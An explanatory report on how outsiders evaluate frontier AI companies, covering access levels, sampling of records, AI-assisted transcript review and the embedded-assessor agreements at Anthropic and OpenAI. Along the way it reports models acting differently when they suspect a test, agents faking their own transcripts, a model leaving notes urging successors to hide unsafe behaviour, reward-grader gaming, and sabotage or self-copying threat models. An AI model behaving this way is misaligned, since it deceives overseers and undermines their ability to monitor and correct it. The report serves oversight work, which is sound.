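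A reviewer's own tests avoid this dependence on the company, but the model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3, whose reasoning sometimes included remarks that it was probably in a test. When researchers deleted those remarks, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer who could only question o3 and read its answers would have underestimated how often it took covert actions.

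Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but only if it writes the suspicion down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, while its written reasoning mentioned this in only 0.8%.

### Why two sources are better than one

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, shows how one source can expose a gap in another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first provided about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. METR also had a copy of the agents' message board. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one.

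Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six. By either count, most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and METR could not have discovered this from the transcripts alone.

OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, estimated that its selection covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set. METR drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely author. It concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. One unattributed message in a random sample of 100 only just supports a figure above 95% at the usual level of confidence. METR also learned from the larger set that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts.

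METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked commands. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that a skilled enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. To detect one, a reviewer would need a record that the agent could not access, such as a network log kept on another system.

A second source adds evidence only if it could differ from the first. A slide copied from a dashboard will always match it, so it can't confirm the dashboard's figures. In the fictional company, the raw session log came from a different system and would have contradicted the dashboard.

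Comparing two lists of incidents also gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a company's ticket system contains 40 incidents, and staff mention 25 in private interviews, 20 of which are also in the tickets. The tickets therefore include 80% of the incidents staff mentioned. If they include 80% of all incidents, there were 50 in total. The two lists together contain 45, so about five are missing from both. This assumes that an incident's chance of being in one list doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. In practice, staff probably remember incidents better if they wrote them up, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing incidents too low.

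### Three levels of access to a model

A reviewer rarely gets all nine kinds of evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators receive into three levels. Most of the detail is about the model, because the paper covers tests of what a model can do.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word it might have written, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access exposes all of the model's internal calculations.

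| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | The company's statements about its own tests; a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Adds detailed methods for the company's tests, and how it configures the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
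| AL3 | White-box | Adds full internal test reports and transcripts, and the rules on which employees can use which systems | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Practice has fallen short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

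An evaluator learns little about the organisation at the first two levels. At AL1, the company may simply answer yes or no when asked whether its own tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI once gave METR such an attestation, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones. Only at AL3 does the evaluator get full test reports and transcripts, which can be used to check whether staff ran a test properly or reported only the favourable runs. AL3 also includes the rules on employees' access to systems, but those rules are formal policy. To find out whether anyone breaks them, the evaluator would also need the access logs.

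Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is already within companies' reach. They found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, but acknowledge that public information may not reflect everything companies provide. They argue that one kind of access cannot fully replace another. An evaluator with every internal document but only black-box access could still miss a hidden behaviour, and one with white-box access but only three days could do little with it.

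### Four levels of assurance about a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the company instead of the model. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AL1 and AAL-1 belong to different schemes.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees of the organisation | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
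|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, release checklists, past incidents, samples of training and testing logs, interviews across teams | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment |
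| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, through several independent teams, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

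Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that do such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies followed the advice.

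The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for establishing actual practice. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of past decisions and asks staff in several departments how they actually make decisions. The AAL-2 auditor could report that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively hiding anything.

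At the higher levels, auditors test those assumptions. They can use compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used its computing power and looking for large amounts that no known project explains. They can also sample logs at random. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

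A correct finding can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, adding a review after a major release or incident, and automating checks for settings that change constantly.

### How many records must a reviewer check?

A reviewer can work out in advance how many records to read. Suppose that a share p of all records contains a breach, such as an agent session without the required monitoring. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n records drawn at random are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, the reviewer needs this probability to be no more than 5%, which gives:

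n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If 1% of records contain a breach, n is 299. If the share is 0.1%, n rises to 2,995.

Reviewers also miss breaches. If a reviewer recognises only 60% of the breaches they examine, the share they can detect falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 498.

| Share of records with a breach | Sample if the reviewer recognises every breach | Sample if the reviewer recognises 60% |
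|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 41 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The first row is the fictional company, whose safety panel could probably have discovered the unmonitored sessions by checking just 24 records.

A clean sample can still miss many breaches. If a reviewer reads 299 random records and finds no breaches, the share of breaches is probably below 1%, but just under 1% of a million sessions is still almost 10,000 breaches. Smaller samples leave more doubt. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all of them had agreed, up to about 17% of the staff could still have held a different view.

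The formula depends on three assumptions.

**The log must be complete.** If the fictional panel had drawn its 24 sessions from the dashboard, which left out unmonitored sessions, it would have found nothing wrong, however many it checked. A reviewer can test for completeness by comparing the number of sessions in the log with a separate record, such as the bill for computing power.

Records must be drawn at random, each with the same chance of selection. The company should fix the list of records before the reviewer chooses the random numbers, so that nobody knows in advance which records to alter.

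**The calculation assumes independent draws.** A reviewer who takes all 299 sessions from one afternoon will see the same few staff, tools and settings, and may learn little more than a handful of sessions would show. Drawing without putting records back also breaks strict independence, but it reduces the number of draws needed. In a log of 10,000 records with 100 breaches, about 294 draws are enough, rather than 299.

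If the company chooses the sample, the formula no longer applies, because nobody outside knows how likely a breach was to be included. The chance could be zero even if the company is honest. OpenAI's search terms for the first 285 transcripts were sensible, but they could only find the kinds of activity its staff already knew to look for.

Reviewers who choose for themselves what to check can make a similar mistake. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs describes security audits in which two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. He calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He is right if the auditors apply their conclusions to the whole company. An auditor who looks where trouble seems most likely can still prove that a problem exists, often faster than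 with a random sample, but can't say how common it is elsewhere.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single disastrous event. If only one record in a million describes an agent breaking into a government website, a reviewer must read 950,000 records for a 95% chance of finding it. The reviewer needs a targeted search, a good alarm or an employee who knows where to look.

### How long the reading takes

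At one minute each, a reviewer can read 299 records in about five hours. Reading 70,000 items would take about 1,167 hours, or nearly five weeks for six people doing nothing else for 40 hours a week. The company would keep producing new records during that time.

One minute is a reasonable estimate for reading a ticket or a short message, but agent transcripts are much longer. METR reports that many of the transcripts it received were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI models process). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were a million tokens long, six people would need more than a year to read a random sample of 299.

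A reviewer who reads only short extracts can miss the many breaches that make sense only in context. For example, a password may appear in one message and be used hours later to enter a system that was off limits. The reviewer therefore needs a way to get through whole transcripts.

### What AI-assisted review gains and risks

METR had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents searched every transcript for a dozen kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and picked out passages for people to read. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI over six days on the company's premises. It says people alone could not have done a similar investigation in that time.

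The agents also made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the faked commands. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the agents' reports often left out key details or were overconfident, although the agents were about as capable as those they were investigating.

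METR also used one of the models under investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the analysis. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have. The model tended to accept the point of view of each agent it read about, which may have made METR's account too charitable. OpenAI provided the model and the credits and limited how fast METR could use them, so it controlled METR's main tool as well as the records.

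Two studies measured how much AI reviewers miss, though neither used records from inside an AI developer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI system that took food and drink orders in South-East Asia and a second AI that checked its conversations. In one batch, the checker caught two of the nine types of problem that people found. In another, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 separate defects. It did worst on problems that developed over several turns of a conversation, which is worrying for anyone reviewing agents that run for days.

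*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) found better results on test cases with known answers. An AI auditor flagged 81.5% of unsafe transcripts, but also 11.8% of safe ones. A version that used the AI only when simple rules raised an alarm caught 37% of unsafe transcripts at first. After tuning, it caught 72.8%, flagged 5.9% of safe transcripts and processed less than a third as much text as the full audit.

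When few transcripts are unsafe, most of the auditor's flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are unsafe. At its measured error rates, the full auditor would flag about 82 of them and about 1,168 safe ones, so only one flag in 15 would be correct. People would have 1,250 transcripts to check instead of 10,000, which is a large reduction but still far too many to read in full.

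The other 18 unsafe transcripts would be among the 8,750 that the AI had cleared. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, a person would need to read well over 1,000 randomly chosen cleared transcripts. Planting known breaches among the records and counting how many the AI finds takes less work. If it finds 12 of 20, the reviewer can use 60% as a rough detection rate in the sampling formula. However, planted breaches resemble the ones people already know about, so the AI may do worse on a kind nobody has seen before.

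## What access do embedded assessors have?

An assessor can sample only the records that a company agrees to open. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to open far more records by letting outsiders work inside their companies. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements. Anthropic gave one organisation broad access and others much less, while OpenAI gave four organisations access to particular parts of its work.

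### The September pledges

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September and committed Anthropic to the idea. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes him as saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

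That phrase doesn't specify which employee he meant, and someone in sales sees very little of a training run. The sensible comparison is with an employee who studies the same risks. A safety researcher at an AI company can normally search the internal chat for news of a failed test and ask the engineer who ran it what happened, without getting anyone's permission.

### What the evaluators asked for

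Several research groups published the terms they wanted before either company announced an agreement with METR or Apollo Research. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommends that assessments cover at least three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Two of its authors, Jacob Charnock and Alejandro Tlaie Boria, had also helped define the access levels AL1 to AL3.

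On 29 September Apollo Research called for "employee-equivalent access". It argued that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers, or try to corrupt the training of its successor.

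METR published its proposal on 14 October. CNA reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Without that disclosure, a reader cannot tell whether an assessor found no problems or was not able to look for them. Timely publication matters because a report that appears after the company has replaced the model can no longer affect how anyone uses it.

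Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said the same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a company might want to protect a new training method while an evaluator suspects that the method taught the model to hide its mistakes.

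The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Having assessors work on the company's premises and devices reduces this risk, and GovAI lists stronger security among the advantages of embedding evaluators.

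### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, as part of a system with three tiers:

- At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact the report, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly.
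- At the top tier, an evaluator gets employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

METR was the only organisation at the top tier when Anthropic announced the system. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

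News coverage differs slightly about the limits on METR's access. The Reuters story carried by CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News says Anthropic may remove the same three categories of information from METR's reports. Both could be true, since METR could infer details it had no access to and include them in a report.

The three exclusions are easy to defend, but each leaves a gap:

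| Excluded category | Reason to exclude it | What METR could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Customers did not agree to let METR read it | Dangerous behaviour that occurs only in customers' use of a model |
| Legally privileged information | The company needs candid legal advice | An account of an incident that lawyers wrote to advise the company |
| Model architecture | Competitors could copy it | A design change that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken monitors that read the written reasoning |

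The gap in legal material may be smaller than it looks. American law protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so METR could still ask an engineer what happened or look at the logs, provided it knew there was something to ask about.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories and appears to have the final say over the text, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted content. For example, METR could say that a redaction removed its main evidence about a faulty monitor and had nothing to do with architecture. Readers could not check this, but they would know how much weight to give the rest of the report, and Anthropic would have to explain the redaction.

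According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR says its report will describe the scope, access and limitations of its work. METR is also well placed to refuse poor terms because it can do without fees from AI companies. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. But it depends on AI companies for free use of their models, and METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among those that have provided it.

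John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that Anthropic's decision was the best news he had seen all week and that he hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit the company, and said one future test would be whether Anthropic adds assessors as its models become more capable.

### Anthropic's terms for SecureBio and Accenture

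SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after this review. That is a natural way to build trust with a new partner, but it means SecureBio has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic is deciding how much SecureBio may see next. A reviewer in this position could easily soften a criticism, even without meaning to. Anthropic can also refuse to let SecureBio publish.

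In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The two companies are discussing tests of Anthropic's models, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. By mid-October the partnership was still at an early stage, and Accenture had narrower access and publication rights than METR.

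Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture already earns money from Anthropic's success. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

Accenture's paid role fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that, under these criteria, evaluators should be independent, for instance by not holding Anthropic's shares or receiving its funding. Accenture fails the funding condition unless Anthropic distinguishes a fee for services from funding, while METR meets it if free access does not count as funding. Payment alone does not make Accenture's work worthless, since auditors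 of company accounts also take fees from the companies they audit. But professional rules restrict the other services those auditors can sell to the same client.

### Apollo Research at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its examples include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. Each organisation's access depends on the assessment it carries out.

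Apollo Research has the longest stated term. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control it or its successors. OpenAI has already published one worrying example, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

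The assessment follows a plan that Apollo had published six weeks earlier. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward subversion. Apollo can examine records of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, for cases in which deception earned a high score.
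2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion. Apollo can question versions of a model saved at different points in training.
3. No model has attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence here includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the company would detect it.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. Its access covers only agreed models and periods. This limit matters most for the claim that no attempts occurred during internal use, because a sample cannot rule out an attempt elsewhere. If Apollo finds none, its conclusion will apply only to the records it examined.

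OpenAI can withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because it dislikes the finding. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

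The rules on interviews are stricter. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this rule in his newsletter, thezvi. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitor for a week in August, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, provided the model and month were within its scope. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public would probably not learn about the monitor.

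Requiring confirmation is sensible, since the engineer might be wrong or repeating gossip. But a request for an attestation would reveal to OpenAI that someone had mentioned the monitor, and if few people on the approved list knew about it, the company could easily guess who.

### METR at OpenAI

METR's agreement with OpenAI is much narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did during training and testing, and the monitoring records.

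If METR can only have one run, the largest is a reasonable place to look for problems, because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the automatic grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. METR can also draw its own samples from the run. After the Hugging Face attack, it at first had to rely on OpenAI's selection.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment's scope is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment. It had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would be broader than a three-week test of the monitors that METR and Redwood Research described in October. The two organisations had agreed on it only provisionally and had not settled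 its scope.

### Transluce at OpenAI

In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, not the models directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail and states that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, safety documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

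OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, describes the kind of tests involved. The fixed tests for its GPT-6.2 models check, for example, whether an agent ignores an explicit refusal of permission, hides what stopped it from finishing a task, or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI says it is still extending these tests to longer interactions and realistic research work.

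Even a broad set of tests can mislead. OpenAI compared models' behaviour in tests and in real use, and found that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behave better when they know someone is watching. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate of bad behaviour. Transluce will have to judge how well each test compares models and how well it estimates the rate of bad behaviour.

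Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether OpenAI vets the other three teams the same way. Vetting is normal for people who will handle secrets, but a company could interpret "conflicts of interest" broadly enough to exclude a critic.

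Transluce controls the content of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, a much wider category than Anthropic's three. Transluce also cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Unreleased agents caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Medicare's statistics portal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar problem in an internal model, it could not tell the public.

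Transluce could inform the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The SSC learns about models largely from OpenAI's managers, so it benefits from a report they cannot edit. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC, or go directly to the SSC. The arrangement depends on the SSC's willingness to act.

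OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. They had not settled the details by November.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire develops tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will use these tools to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, which could catch problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning.

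OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments. They will use the findings to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a team whose main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve training is closer to a consultant than to an oversight body.

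### How the terms compare

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the four agreements at OpenAI. "Not established" does not mean that a contract omits the point or that a company has refused to disclose it. The OpenAI entries on internal chat come from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale and told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages.

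| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not established | Four months | Not established | Six weeks | Not established |
| Systems | Roughly what the risk assessment teams use | Agreed models, training records and monitoring systems | Records and saved models from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Model internals; extent not established |
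| Internal chat | Not established | None | None | None | None |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before others talk | Not established | Researchers who can give context; rules not established | Not established |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
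| Payment | None; free access and tokens | Not established | None; free access and tokens | None; OpenAI pays for computing and equipment | Not established |
| Escalation | Not established | OpenAI has a disputes procedure; steps not established | As for Apollo Research | OpenAI contact, executives, SSC; or directly to the SSC | As for Apollo Research |

Most of the missing information concerns METR and Goodfire. Transluce plans to publicly document its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If all embedded assessors did the same, readers could compare agreements without piecing them together from announcements and press interviews. Missing permissions would also be easier to notice, although the standard itself does not give assessors more access.

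### Do OpenAI's terms match Altman's pledge?

Embedded assessors do not have "employee-like" access, if that means seeing close to what a safety researcher at OpenAI can see. Transluce says its own agreement does not give it that much access. Von Arx objected to the narrow scopes and said that only two of the four assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

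Internal chat matters because people use it to discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report. After Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, investigators used the company's Slack messages to work out who knew what. OpenAI could give assessors the channels about the training run or monitor they are examining. It has good reasons not to open its whole chat system to outsiders, since the system contains personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety.

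Mowshowitz makes a more serious criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is mostly right, though Apollo might discover a near miss during internal use, and Transluce's second assessment could show whether managers heed their own tests before a release. No team is assigned to find out whether OpenAI granted exceptions to its rules, skipped a required review or overruled an objection. Mira Murati testified that an executive had told a colleague that a model did not need a safety review. If that happened again, all four teams could do their work well and never learn of it.

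The four scopes also leave out one of GovAI's three recommended areas, the permissions and security controls on internal agents. Weak controls were a large part of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, but none of the four organisations has a stated assignment to examine them. All four will study alignment in some way, and Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

The assessments are also not continuous. A six-week visit covers less than 12% of a year. Assessors can read records from before they arrived, as Transluce will, but they cannot question a decision while managers are still making it. Nobody has promised they will be there for the next large training run.

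OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models "that are the most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims".

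There is no agreed standard, as Anthropic also acknowledges, and GovAI's recommendations, METR's proposal and AEF-1 are not binding. But Altman compared the assessors' access with an employee's rather than promising to meet an industry standard, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see.

It is also hard to blame OpenAI's narrow terms on doubts about outsiders. Anthropic had given METR broad access a month earlier, and METR is no less competent or trustworthy when it works with OpenAI. OpenAI may have its own security concerns after a summer of incidents, but it would need to explain why they rule out access that a direct competitor considers safe.

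A narrow assignment has some merit, because a team with four months to study one training run could reach a firm conclusion about it, while six people who can look anywhere in a company may examine everything superficially. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but considered the four projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Apollo also called its pilot an ambitious first step, less than two months after arguing that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access.

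OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. The pilots may well satisfy the accord but fall short of the pledge.

### Does Anthropic pass the same test?

Anthropic comes closer to keeping its promise. METR has access across the company's risk work, employees can speak more freely to METR's staff, and METR's reports can cover Anthropic's practices as well as its models. This lets METR check whether Anthropic follows its own policies, which no assessor at OpenAI has clearly agreed to do. Whether METR will do so depends on its priorities.

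Anthropic also controls who gets this access. It chose METR, designed the three tiers, and decides when an evaluator moves between them. Experts told Reuters that letting companies choose their evaluators raises doubts about the evaluators' independence, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules would let Anthropic place a respected but friendly organisation at the top tier and keep a tougher one at the lowest, where Anthropic can prevent publication. The risk of a friendly evaluator at the top tier is less pressing for now, because METR has a record of finding faults in Anthropic's safety work.

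Anthropic did not initially offer METR the publication rights it eventually got. A Reuters source said the company became more open as the talks went on. METR's reputation and independent funding probably gave it some bargaining power. A smaller evaluator that needed the work might have accepted the first offer.

The duration of METR's access and the conditions under which Anthropic could end it are not publicly established. These are the most important missing terms, because METR's broad access is secure only if METR can keep it after publishing something damaging. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by committing to a fixed term and agreeing to publish its reasons if it ended the access early.

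### Developments since the announcements

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. As of 23 November, its list of publications did not include a report from the new assessment at OpenAI, and Apollo had not said when its four months would begin. If Transluce's pilot starts on time, it will end in mid-January 2027. The SSC should then have an unredacted assessment of tests that OpenAI relies on to decide whether a model is safe to release.

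## What have outsiders with inside access found?

While METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later described these tests, its first work with AI companies, as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It did not consider them oversight, though some people took them for audits. METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed to consider them before a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not train GPT-4 further and never saw the version that OpenAI released. METR has since worked with several companies on better terms and has learned things that the companies' own documents left out.

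### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

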